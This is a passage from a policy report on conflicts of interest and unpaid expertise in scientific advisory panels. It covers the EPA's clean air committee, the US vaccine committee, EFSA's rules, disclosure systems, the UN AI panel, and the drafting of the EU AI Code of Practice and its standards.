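In 2022, under the next president, most members of a new CASAC also favoured the volunteers' recommended annual limit of 8 to 10, and in 2024 the agency set it at 9. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because some of the same people were involved both times. Several of the volunteers were by then advising CASAC officially, and Frey had taken a senior job at the EPA.

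The episode shows that volunteers can produce a full technical review without official standing, but these volunteers couldn't make the agency respond to it. If CASAC had made the same recommendation in 2019, the agency would have had to explain why it was keeping the old limits. Opponents also had a reason to dismiss the work, because its host, the Union of Concerned Scientists, campaigns for stricter pollution rules and was suing the agency over the grant ban.

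Independent AI experts would find it harder to copy Frey's group, because much of the evidence on a new AI model is held by the company that built it. Most of the evidence on air pollution is in published studies, which Frey's group could read as easily as the official committee could. If the European Commission dissolved its Scientific Panel and the members went on meeting, they could discuss published tests but could no longer get company documents through the AI Office.

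### The dismissals of 2021 and 2025

In 2021 Joe Biden's EPA administrator, Michael Regan, dismissed every member of both panels. He cited the grant ban and the loss of the specialist panels as reasons to start again. Two of the Trump appointees he removed from CASAC later returned to it, according to The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees*.

Donald Trump's second administration did the same within days of taking office. Members of both panels learned by email on 28 January 2025 that the EPA was "resetting" the membership (Michigan Public, 2025). The agency later described this as a way to reverse the politicisation of the panels under Biden.

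CASAC then had no members for more than a year. The seven people named in EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory* (2026) include two officials from state agencies, an employee of the steelmaker Nucor and an employee of Orion Engineered Carbons. None is an academic researcher, although many academics were nominated, according to *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel* (Reilly and Guillén, 2026). The physician's seat went to an ophthalmologist. For 50 years it had gone to heart and lung specialists and others who had studied the effects of air pollution, Joselow (2026) reported in The New York Times.

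The National Association of Scholars defends the appointments in *NAS Welcomes EPA Appointments to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee*. It calls two of the new members, the chair Tony Cox and the statistician Stanley Young, eminent, though it acknowledges links to both. It also thinks Young's removal from the Science Advisory Board in 2021 was legally doubtful.

The new Science Advisory Board, by contrast, has 37 members, of whom 21 (57%) are academics and five come from industry, according to Bloomberg Tax's *EPA Chief Zeldin Names New Members of Science Advisory Board* (2026). The share of academics is higher than in March 2018. The same administrator appointed both this board and the panel with no academics within six weeks. Evidently, an agency's leaders can change a panel's make-up as much by choosing its members as by writing a rule about who is eligible.

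The new CASAC held its first public meeting on 22 July 2026. Beforehand, former members and two campaign groups argued in the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN, UCS, and former chartered CASAC Members' Comments for the Public Meeting* (2026) that the committee should be made up of experts without financial conflicts rather than stakeholders. They also asked for the specialist panels to be restored. The two groups were recruiting former advisers to an independent clean air group like the 2019 one, according to Borst (2026) in *Dismissed EPA science advisers reconvene under nonprofits*. They planned another for children's health because the terms of the EPA's volunteer children's health committee ran out in February. The agency had appointed no successors by the end of September, as former members of that committee (2026) complained in a letter.

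The administration has abolished many other US committees. In *Attacks on Independent Science and How We're Fighting Back* (2026), Gretchen Goldman, who heads the Union of Concerned Scientists, counts 194 terminations in 2025, compared with 23 the year before.

Repeated dismissals of members may eventually make the panels less useful to the administrations that appoint them. Courts have given CASAC's views a lot of weight because they regard it as expert and independent. A lawyer at Foley Hoag thinks judges could stop giving its views that weight if every president replaces the members, though he calls his own suspicions about the latest dismissals cynical.

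### The vaccine committee

In June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, whose recommendations on vaccine use in the United States affect which vaccines insurers must cover. He cited what he called the committee's persistent conflicts of interest.

Two months later Genevieve Kanter, who had earlier studied the FDA's drug committees, and her colleagues published a count of those conflicts in the medical journal *JAMA*. The share of the committee's members who declared one had fallen from 43% in 2000, when Kennedy's complaint would have been much more accurate, to 5% in 2024, or about one person on a committee of 17.

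The count covers only conflicts that members declared, so the true figure may be higher. Even if it were several times higher, recusing or removing the members with conflicts would have dealt with the problem. Dismissing everyone makes sense only if the objection is to something the members share, such as their opinions. At least two of the first eight replacements had been expert witnesses in lawsuits against the vaccine maker Merck. That is also a financial tie, though it would bias advice in the opposite direction.

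### Europe's food safety panels

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) uses panels of outside scientists to assess pesticides, food additives and genetically modified crops for the EU. It is a closer match for AI than the EPA is, because it has had to write rules for a field in which universities and companies often work together.

EFSA's 2017 independence policy introduced a two-year cooling-off period. A scientist who had worked or consulted for a company with an interest in a panel's subject could not join that panel until two years after the work ended. She could not own shares in affected companies, and private money could make up no more than 25% of the research budget she managed. EFSA could still invite someone who failed these tests as a "hearing expert", who answers the panel's questions but takes no part in drafting or deciding.

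Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, thought the exclusion rules at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) were too weak. Using a broader definition of conflict of interest than EFSA's, it calculated in 2017 that 46% of EFSA's panel members had financial conflicts, down from 59% in 2013. It objected mainly that EFSA compared a scientist's interests only with the subject of her own panel. A food company's consultant might therefore be able to join a panel on a different subject while another EFSA panel assessed that company's products. The European Parliament had called for a cooling-off period that covered ties to any company whose products EFSA assesses.

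EFSA's managers replied that governments encourage scientists to work with industry, so excluding everyone who does would deprive the panels of many of the best ones. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. When the European Commission reviewed EU food law in 2018, it found that EFSA did have trouble attracting experts, but it blamed the low compensation, the time the work takes and the little credit scientists get for it in their careers, none of which looser independence rules would fix.

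### Company ties, public grants and opinions

People who want someone off a panel tend to call any reason for doubting that person a conflict of interest. An AI regulator needs separate rules for ties to the companies it regulates, public research grants, and known opinions, because each creates different risks.

When an adviser has a tie to a regulated company, the company paying her stands to gain or lose money from her advice. The direction of any bias is also fairly predictable, since most companies want rules that are cheap to follow. Such ties are the strongest case for exclusion, though evidence from drug committees suggests that the size of their effect on advice varies a good deal with the kind of tie.

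A public grant comes from a body that is supposed to want accurate advice, but it still carries some risk, because a researcher may avoid criticising the agency that funds her or may favour a method she developed with its money. The size of the risk depends on who controls the money. Outside reviewers usually choose who receives a competitive grant, while officials may be able to renew or cancel a contract as they please. METR's contract to help the AI Office with methods for assessing loss of control is closer to the second case.

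Holding an opinion is not a conflict of interest. Specialists are supposed to reach conclusions about their subject, and a regulator that excluded everyone who had published one would be left with people who had given it little thought. The usual way to guard against one-sided advice is to balance the views on a panel, as American law requires for advisory committees. Congress has sometimes blurred the distinction between opinions and conflicts of interest. In 2015 it asked the EPA to consider advisers' public statements as well as their grants if it drew up a policy on financial bias.

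### Three candidates for an AI panel

Suppose a regulator is setting up a panel to decide how developers must test whether their models can help someone with biological weapons, and three people apply.

Anna designs such tests at a large AI company but, unusually, owns no shares in it. Ben is a professor with a competitive €900,000 grant from the regulator to develop a new test. Carla is a professor with no outside funding who has written several articles calling for a halt to training more powerful models.

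| Rule | Anna (company employee) | Ben (public grant) | Carla (known opinion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Scientific Panel | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |
| EPA before 2017 | Allowed on rules for the whole industry | Allowed, except on his own project | Allowed |
| EPA's 2017 directive | Same as before 2017 | Barred | Allowed |
| EFSA's 2017 policy | Barred until two years after she leaves | Allowed | Allowed |

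Anna probably knows the most about testing unreleased models, but her employer would have to pay for any tests the panel required. The regulator could use her as EFSA uses hearing experts. She would explain what her company's tests miss and answer questions, then leave before the panel drafted anything.

If Anna quit her job, the EU's rule would let her apply the next day, while EFSA's would make her wait two years. Much of what she knows about AI could be out of date by then. A wait of six months or a year might be a better compromise, if she also stayed out of decisions about her old employer's models for longer than that.

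Ben should be on the panel. He would have to step aside when it compared his test with a rival's, which could be awkward if there are only two or three good tests. The regulator should also ask what else supports his laboratory. If it depends on free computing from AI companies, that tie to companies the regulator oversees is more worrying than the grant.

Carla should be on the panel too, preferably with someone who thinks strict rules are premature. Each would have a reason to look for mistakes in the other's argument. Carla should step aside if the panel is judging whether a company broke the rules and she has already said publicly that it did. If a campaign group started paying her to make her case, she would also have a financial interest to declare.

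Candidates will often combine these features, so a regulator should test a draft rule on the people it might appoint. The EPA apparently never counted how many of its advisers held grants before it barred grant holders. In a field as small as AI evaluation, the count would take an official a few days, and it might show that a rule against all company support, including free model access, would exclude nearly everyone who has tested a frontier model before its release.

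## Whether disclosure protects the regulator

A regulator that has too few advisers to exclude everyone with a tie can ask them to declare their ties instead. This takes little effort and keeps their expertise available. If a panel member's laboratory gets money from an AI developer, officials who know about it can treat her advice on that developer with more caution, or give the task to someone else.

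An adviser still has a tie after declaring it. How much the declaration helps depends on who reads it, what they can do about it, and how the adviser behaves afterward. Some experiments suggest that advisers behave worse after declaring a tie.

### Five disclosure systems

The EU's Scientific Panel publishes its members' declarations of interest, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which uses outside experts to assess drugs, does the same. The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes less, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose volunteer authors review climate research for governments, keeps individual forms confidential. American special government employees also usually file confidential forms.

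| System | What advisers declare, and for what period | Sums | Who reviews it | Who can read it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Scientific Panel | Jobs, contracts, grants, shares and non-monetary support, including close family's interests; past five years | Shares count above €10,000 or from 5% of the votes | The panel's secretariat | Anyone | Limits on tasks, recusal, dismissal |
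| EMA | Jobs, consulting, advisory roles, shares, drug trials, grants to the employer; usually three years, longer for some jobs | Names of companies, but not sums | Agency staff | Anyone, in a searchable database | Limits that depend on the tie and the expert's role, or exclusion |
| WHO | Jobs, consulting, research support, investments, patents, public statements; mostly four years | Asks for amounts; investments count above $5,000 | WHO staff | The public sees a summary | Partial or full exclusion |
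| IPCC | "Significant and relevant" professional and financial interests; current ones only | Only significant interests count | A standing committee for senior posts, other IPCC officials for most authors | Reviewers | The expert must resolve the conflict or leave, with rare exceptions |
| US special government employees | Income sources, assets, debts, outside posts, agreements about future jobs; usually 12 months | Assets count above $1,000, but exact values are not required | The agency's ethics officials | Usually only officials | Recusal, a waiver, or prosecution for breaking the conflict rules |

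Public declarations don't necessarily come with strict rules. An American adviser's form is usually secret, but she can face criminal charges if she works on a matter that affects her own finances. A member of the EU's panel declares more, and to a wider audience, but the main penalty is dismissal.

Publishing disclosures lets outsiders look for conflicts that officials overlook. Researchers could compare FDA advisers' ties with their votes only because the FDA disclosed many of the ties. But people may answer more fully, and more of them may agree to serve, if their finances are kept confidential. Confidentiality probably matters more to the IPCC, which needs hundreds of unpaid authors, than to a panel of 60.

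Amounts matter too, because a reader who learns only that a professor has consulted for a company can't tell a €500 lecture fee from a €200,000 contract. The WHO sensibly instructs reviewers, on its disclosure form, to assume that an interest is significant if the expert leaves out the amount.

### The United Nations panel

A dispute in 2026 concerned the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has much weaker disclosure arrangements. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February from a list the Secretary-General drew up after receiving more than 2,600 applications. The members review existing research and write an annual report for governments.

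The United Nations' scientific panel on AI doesn't regulate anyone, so a member's conflict of interest can't directly distort a decision about a company, as it could at the EU's AI Office. It can still do harm, because officials in most countries are poorly placed to check what the panel tells them. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, published in July 2026, found that most countries lack the technical expertise to assess the strongest models.

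The UN's panel is open to company employees, and its *Panel Members* page lists people who work for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank. The EU's independence rule would bar most or all of them. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, also sits on the EU's. His declaration for the EU panel is public, but the UN's page has none for him or any other member.

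#### What the resolution requires

The panel's founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025), requires candidates to disclose all conflicts of interest when they are nominated, and members to keep doing so after their appointment. An earlier draft (United Nations, 2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose, though it explicitly mentioned "potential and perceived" conflicts as well as actual ones. The final text dropped those words but still covers any interest that "may affect impartiality or independence".

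The resolution doesn't name anyone to review the disclosures, require the UN to publish them, or set out what happens when a member has a conflict. It is stricter about donors, whose contributions should be "made public in the interest of full transparency".

Politics explains some of these gaps. Governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. By contrast, a plenary of all member states decides the rules of procedure at the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, including the rules on conflicts of interest.

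Ukraine raised a conflict of interest when the General Assembly appointed the members. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine was concerned about an expert nominated by Russia. Without published declarations, outsiders had little basis for judging the complaint.

#### The July criticism

The General Assembly created the panel without giving it new money. When a reporter asked how an organisation running out of cash would support the panel, the Secretary-General said he was sure there would be many ways to find funding, according to a United Nations transcript. The July report thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and adds that the panel could not have done its work without them.

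In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026), Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden objected that the report disclosed too little. They pointed out that it gave no amounts or conditions, did not separate money from help in kind, and included no declarations from members. They are correct on each point. The report's last page lists the four donors under a single acknowledgement of "financial and in-kind contributions".

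Tucker and colleagues added that this was "not evidence of capture". They also asked how the panel chose its priorities, and thought its emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matched the research interests of some of its best-known members. This is a reasonable question about method, but a financial declaration wouldn't answer it, because a researcher can think her own subject is the most important one without earning anything from it.

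The critics also had connections, disclosed at the end of the article. One critic, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism, had received grants from the Omidyar Network.

#### The September allegations

On 25 September, Ahmed (2026) alleged in the British news outlet Byline Times that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, naming OpenAI and Anthropic. He also reported in the article, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

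One of the panel's four donors, Omidyar Network, announced in April 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, alongside the Ford Foundation and the Nathan Cummings Foundation (Omidyar Network, 2024). The announcement gives the purchase as just under 50,000 shares but doesn't make clear whether that was Omidyar Network's portion or the total for all three. ImpactAlpha's *Omidyar Network, Kapor Capital and SF Foundation commit $25 million* reports that the three foundations invested a combined $7.5 million.

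The announcement doesn't establish whether Omidyar still held the shares in 2026, or which part of the organisation bought them (the UN specifically thanks the Omidyar Network Fund). Its only mention of OpenAI is a criticism of the company's "governance failures", which doesn't support the allegation about OpenAI. A donor's investment also doesn't show that the donor influenced the report, or that any member gained from it.

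In its defence, the UN says that members must disclose their interests, that the secretariat doesn't direct their scientific work, and that their findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The last point partly answers Tucker and colleagues, who feared that governments might filter the panel's reports as they do the IPCC's summaries, which they approve line by line. According to the July report, the people who helped with editing and drafting answered to the panel on questions of content. Members have also promised not to take instructions from any government or other source.

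These safeguards mostly deal with people telling the panel what to write. They are less suited to financial interests, because an adviser who owns shares in a company can favor it without being told to. If the UN has reviewed panel members' interests and handled them well, it could show this by publishing the declarations and a list of recusals, and readers would then rely less on newspapers for this information.

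### When disclosure makes advice worse

Even a complete and public declaration might not help the person taking the advice. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) by asking students to guess how much money was in jars of coins. The guessers saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers could examine the jars more closely, and each suggested a value to a guesser.

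Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. The others earned more when it was high, which gave them a conflict of interest. Some of the guessers advised by this second group learned how their adviser was paid, and the rest did not. The table shows the averages.

| How the adviser earned more | Adviser's suggestion | Guesser's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| From an accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 |
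| From a high guess, undisclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| From a high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure made the guessers more sceptical. Their estimates were $3.35 below the advice without disclosure and $6.02 below it with disclosure, a difference of $2.67. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, so the estimates ended up $1.33 higher than without disclosure. Guessers earned less when they knew about the conflict, and their advisers earned more.

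Cain and his colleagues suggested two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. An adviser who expects her advice to be discounted may exaggerate to compensate. She may also feel freer to exaggerate because the other person has been warned.

The guessers knew which way their advisers were biased but had no good way of working out by how much. Officials rarely know the size of the bias either, although Crawford and Sobel's theory assumes that the listener does.

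The experiment probably overstates the danger for regulators. The students were playing a short game, while a panel member has a reputation to protect. Her declaration is also part of a long form on a website, so she may not have it in mind when she drafts advice, which would make her less likely to feel that it gives her permission to exaggerate. But officials are also less likely to remember the declaration when they read her advice.

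#### Advisers who can avoid a conflict

The coin advisers couldn't get rid of their conflict of interest because the experimenters had assigned it to them, but many real advisers can get rid of theirs. In the three experiments in *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict. The advisers were playing for real money, and accepting the conflict gave them a reason to offer biased advice.

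Advisers who knew they would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to turn it down. Voluntary disclosure had a similar effect, since advisers without a conflict could say so. Sah and Loewenstein's explanation is that people dislike looking biased and would rather have nothing to disclose.

The two sets of results are compatible, and together they suggest that disclosure in AI should work best when experts can give up the ties they would have to declare. A professor can sell her shares or refuse a consulting fee and still do her research. If she has to publish such ties, she may decide that they aren't worth the embarrassment. But a researcher who tests unreleased models can't do that work without access from the companies, so she will keep this tie and declare it. Officials then get advice from someone with a declared conflict, which is closer to the situation in the coin experiment.

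METR fits this pattern because it refuses company money but accepts model access and free computing. There is no evidence that disclosure rules led it to adopt this policy.

### What financial forms leave out

Most disclosure forms were designed for people with salaries, consulting fees, research grants and shares in listed companies. Advisers on AI often have interests that are harder to value or don't fit the questions.

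#### Shares without a market price

Unlike listed shares, shares in a private company have no market price that anyone can look up. They are usually valued at the price investors paid in the last funding round, which can be a year old. A researcher might have had Anthropic shares worth €9,000 at the start of 2023, below the €10,000 threshold on the EU's form. The same shares would be worth about €2 million at the valuation reported as likely in May 2026, ignoring dilution.

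The EU's rules require members to update their declarations when their circumstances change, and a stake's value crossing the threshold presumably counts. But the member has to notice the change. A simpler rule would require members to declare any stake in an AI developer, whatever it is worth.

American ethics rules are stricter about small private holdings than about larger public ones. An adviser who owns up to $15,000 of a company's listed shares can usually take part in decisions about that company. The exemption doesn't cover unlisted shares, so an adviser with $500 of those would need a waiver or have to step aside.

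Employees of AI companies may also have financial interests other than shares. OpenAI, for example, used to give staff "profit participation units", which entitled them to part of its profits. A former employee could honestly say she had no shares even if most of her wealth depended on the company's profits. Disclosure forms should therefore cover options, profit rights and holdings in investment funds that own stakes in AI developers.

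#### Model access and computing credits

The WHO's form, like the EU's, covers non-monetary research support (the WHO's threshold is $1,000), so an adviser would probably have to list free computing credits on it. It is harder to tell from the form how much her work depends on them.

Suppose a laboratory receives €300,000 a year in public grants and €200,000 of credits from an AI developer. Its private share of funding is zero if officials count only cash, but 40% if they include the credits at their normal price. The European Food Safety Authority's 2017 limit on private research money was 25%, so an AI regulator that copied this limit would find the laboratory within it under the first method and over it under the second.

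Early access to a model has no normal price. It is valuable because it lets a researcher publish papers before anyone else, and the company can usually withdraw it. A regulator could ask the researcher which of her current projects would have to stop if the company ended her access, rather than asking for an amount. If all of them would stop, she depends on the company more than she would if it paid her a modest fee.

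#### Jobs that advisers hope to get

Advisers who fill in a confidential US disclosure form must report any agreement for future employment, such as a job they have accepted at an AI company, but not the hope of an offer. The IPCC's definition of a conflict of interest covers only current interests.

A disclosure form can't record an adviser's hope of future payment or a job. This gap matters because some FDA advisers received payments after their votes. A regulator can still require advisers to report job talks with a developer as soon as the talks begin, and take them off work that affects that developer.

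#### Funders with stakes in developers

A researcher who lists a foundation grant on a disclosure form has usually answered the question fully, but the form doesn't show what the foundation or its donors own. For example, it wouldn't show that the Omidyar Network bought Anthropic shares. Several technology investors who give money to AI research have also backed AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt took part, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Anthropic*.

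The direction of any bias is harder to predict here than with a company salary. Omidyar Network presented its investment as support for the safe development of AI, and a funder with this aim may well want strict rules. But strict rules could also help a company that already meets them and hurt its competitors. If a grantee doesn't know what her funder owns, those holdings can hardly influence her directly, but they could still affect which researchers the funder supports.

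One official could keep a list of the main funders of AI research and their known stakes in developers, and compare it with each adviser's declaration. This would save 60 advisers a lot of time investigating their funders' investments. The regulator could also ask large funders to publish their holdings.

#### Evidence from the developers

An adviser with no ties to declare may still rely on information from people who have them. Tucker and colleagues noted that the UN panel warned about developers assessing their own systems, yet based many of its claims about AI's abilities on evidence from developers or groups close to them. The panel could hardly have avoided this, since outsiders often can't run the same tests, but it could have marked which results came from developers and which others had reproduced. A regulator should ask for the same marking in any technical advice it receives, alongside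 the advisers' own declarations.

### Review, recusal, balance and checks

Suppose a professor on a regulator's panel has declared that her laboratory gets €200,000 in credits from a developer. The regulator wants help designing a test that the developer's next model will have to pass. Officials must decide what to do with her declaration.

Before an expert's disclosure can protect the regulator, someone has to review it, preferably someone who doesn't need her help. On the EU's panel, a secretariat run jointly by the AI Office and the Commission's research service reviews disclosures. The AI Office is also the main user of the panel's advice, so it has some reason to overlook a conflict when a deadline is close and the expert is the best person available. Tucker and colleagues recommend that the UN panel set up a standing conflict-of-interest committee, and an AI regulator could do the same.

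The reviewers should also check sources other than the disclosure form. FDA staff don't, and the journal Science found relevant ties in advisers' own published papers. An AI regulator could search the professor's recent papers for company funding and company co-authors in an afternoon. Trinity College Dublin's *Big AI's control of narrative and regulation poses significant threat* describes a 2026 study of the AI industry's influence on policy. It calls for conflict declarations in regulation, and also at conferences and in journals that publish work on AI's effects on society. If researchers had to make both kinds of declaration, officials could compare what they told the regulator with what they told the conferences and journals.

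Officials need to declare their interests too. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* reports that the same study found many examples of public officials who owned equity in companies they regulated. An official with shares in the developer the professor has ties to would be a poor choice to review her disclosure form.

The regulator then has to decide which work the volunteer can do. Like one of EFSA's hearing experts, she might explain how existing tests fail but leave the room before the panel sets the pass mark. The regulator should put this decision in writing so that the chair can enforce it and outsiders can see how often members step aside.

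Regulators can themselves create conflicts of interest. The AI Office may ask a member of the Scientific Panel to carry out an official evaluation of a model while she is already working on a related task for the panel. Under the European Commission's rules, officials must consider whether the evaluation would affect her independence on the panel task, and give the panel task to another member if it would.

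If the professor helps write the test, the regulator should pair her with someone who has a reason to look for its weaknesses, such as a researcher who has published a rival test or criticised the developer, and give both the same evidence. Officials then don't have to guess how much to discount her advice, a guess the students in the coin experiment made badly.

Finally, the regulator can check her work. Its own staff, or a laboratory without support from the developer, could try the draft test on a model already known to be dangerous and see whether the model passes. This would catch a test that is too easy for whatever reason, including an honest mistake or a tie she never declared. A small regulator will have to save such checks for the advice that matters most.

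## Who pays for free advice

Declarations and recusals apply only to people who volunteer, and many capable people don't because they can't afford to work unpaid. Someone who gives a regulator a day a week for a year usually has an employer or funder who pays for that time. A freelance evaluator has neither, and a charity with three staff can rarely spare one of them. Relying on unpaid work therefore reduces the pool of applicants.

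### What the Scientific Panel pays for

The European Commission pays members of its Scientific Panel only when they serve as rapporteur or contributor on a task the AI Office has requested. If that year's budget allows, it covers the other members' travel costs, and their subsistence if the secretariat thinks it appropriate. Yet the Commission said in its call for applicants that all 60 members should expect to attend regular meetings, prepare for them and comment on draft documents.

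Under the European Commission's regulation, members are paid only for work that the AI Office requests, so they appear to go unpaid when they prepare a qualified alert about a model on their own initiative. The office could perhaps treat the alert as a requested task and pay for it, but the members would then be asking for money from the office they were trying to push to act.

The regulation sets no day rate but refers to Article 237 of the EU's financial rules. CINEA, an EU agency for climate and infrastructure projects, pays experts hired under that article at most €450 a day. The European Commission's portal for outside experts lists the same figure, with a normal limit of €90,000 per expert over four years, which is 200 days' work. If the panel uses this rate, a month of 20 to 22 working days is worth €9,000 to €9,900, though a member who spends that month on her own alert is paid nothing.

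By public-sector standards, €450 a day is respectable. Over 220 working days it would come to €99,000, well above the roughly €60,400 that an AI Office specialist with ten years' experience would earn, although the expert pays national tax on it and has no employment contract. It is far less than the seven-figure pay that Transformer reported at top AI companies, since $1 million a year is about $4,500 a day.

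Most panel members work at universities, which keep paying their salaries. This makes the universities the panel's main sponsors and gives them some say over it. The European Commission's *Contracts*, a guide for experts on EU funding programmes, reminds them to get their employer's permission if they need it, and panel members may need it too. A member's declaration of interests names her employer, but it doesn't show whether her department counts panel work as part of her job or expects her to do it in the evenings. Members who are expected to do it in the evenings are more likely to have stopped volunteering by their second year.

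The pay rule also favours some kinds of work over others. Members earn a fee for helping the AI Office draft a template at its request, but they aren't paid for work they start themselves because they think the office has overlooked a dangerous model. This probably matters little to a tenured professor but a good deal to someone who lives on short contracts.

### Drafting the Code of Practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI relied even more heavily on unpaid work. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) offered no pay to participants or to the chairs and vice-chairs of the working groups. The chairs had to turn everyone's comments into successive drafts. They also had to be available every week from September 2024 to April 2025, with "intensive working periods", and have no financial interest that could affect their independence. The AI Office appointed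 13 chairs and vice-chairs, and the code came out in July 2025, about three months late.

Few people can take on that much work without a fee or company money. Those who can are mostly salaried academics, or staff of non-profits whose donors approve of the work. The independence rule kept the companies from paying the chairs, who still needed financial support from someone else.

#### Access for model providers

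Around 1,000 people besides the chairs took part, though not on equal terms. The call described model providers as the code's "main addressees" and offered them separate workshops with the chairs in every drafting round. It promised to keep other participants informed, for example by sharing the minutes.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, written with the campaign group LobbyControl, counts 15 US companies on the reported list for these workshops, nearly half of the total. About 350 other organisations had no access to the workshops, and the campaigners' sources said the minutes never arrived. In the larger meetings, these organisations submitted questions through an online platform and voted on each other's questions. Officials normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves and could react to a speaker only with emojis.

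Google made the opposite complaint in January 2025, when it told the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed the model developers. This was true in number of participants. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels. His claim about the channels is hard to reconcile with the AI Office's call, which set up a channel for providers alone.

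A better defence of the workshops is that the AI Act lets the AI Office invite providers to help draw up the code, and gives everyone else a supporting role. The code would also have been of little use if no provider were willing to sign it. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said the arrangement could count as a compromise, since the office included civil society when it did not have to, and gave providers direct access in return.

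#### Time to read the drafts

Even with equal access, the smaller groups would have struggled to keep up. Participants had two weeks to comment in writing on each draft, and the third draft came nearly a month late and without notice. Many civil society groups had only one or two people following the whole process, while a company with a policy department can divide the work among its staff. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council never received a full list of participants, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies.

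Civil society groups got a workshop of their own only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a rights organisation, said officials told the groups that only minor changes were still possible. In June 2025, with the text almost finished, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) objected in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access.

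The third draft did make one change that companies had asked for. It moved "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the risks that developers must assess to an optional list, as Google and Microsoft had requested in identical wording. This doesn't show that the workshops caused the change, because the two companies made the request in papers they sent to EU governments.

#### The paid contractors

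The Commission did pay for some help with the drafting, hiring the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS. According to insiders, the three organisations prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. Wavestone won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which works with several model providers. CEPS charges corporate members such as Google and Meta €15,000 to €30,000 a year. Euronews (2025) reported that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl had prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman about these ties.

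Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. Much of the work was also logistical, but with so many participants, whoever summarises the comments has some influence over what the chairs read. The Commission required the unpaid chairs to be independent, and it should have been at least as strict with the firms it paid. Participants in its next code, on labelling AI-generated content, are also unpaid, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Seeks Stakeholders for Code of Practice*.

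### The standards committee

For high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the Act leaves much of the technical detail to standards. The Commission asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them, and their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the text. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that once the EU has published a standard, a system certified to it is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Act.

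Committee members don't have to be independent of the companies. They typically pay their own travel and hotel bills, and organisations join through national standards bodies that charge membership fees. CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of members, so for *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who appeared to be involved. Of these, 78 (55%) represented companies (54) or consultancies (24), 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) came from civil society.

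These figures are rough. The Commission put the real membership at more than 200, and consultants have more reason than trade unionists to advertise a seat on the committee. If there were exactly 200 members, the share from companies and consultancies could be from 39% to 68%, depending on who the 57 members not counted were. But the Commission accepted that industry is the majority. It called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards, and said that civil society clearly had more experts here than in other areas of safety regulation.

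A count of members also leaves out how much time each can give. An officer on one national committee said that about 20 people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) describes how large multinationals maintain teams of standards experts, while small firms, academics and non-profits struggle to keep contributing.

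A multinational can also join the national body in each country where it has an office. One expert recalled a meeting in which people from seven countries, who all had the same line manager, voiced very similar opinions and gave the appearance of consensus.

The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment, but they have no vote. Natalia Giorgi, who follows the standards work for Europe's trade unions, said that gathering feedback and attending meetings was a full-time job. An expert from another non-profit waited nine months for access to the documents. People outside the committee also find it hard to check the finished standards, because the standards bodies sell them to cover part of their funding.

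Small choices of wording can be worth a lot to a company. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that both the standards and the code of practice leave providers considerable discretion over how they comply. Someone who reads the draft once, late at night, can easily miss a phrase that creates such discretion.

#### Why the standards were late

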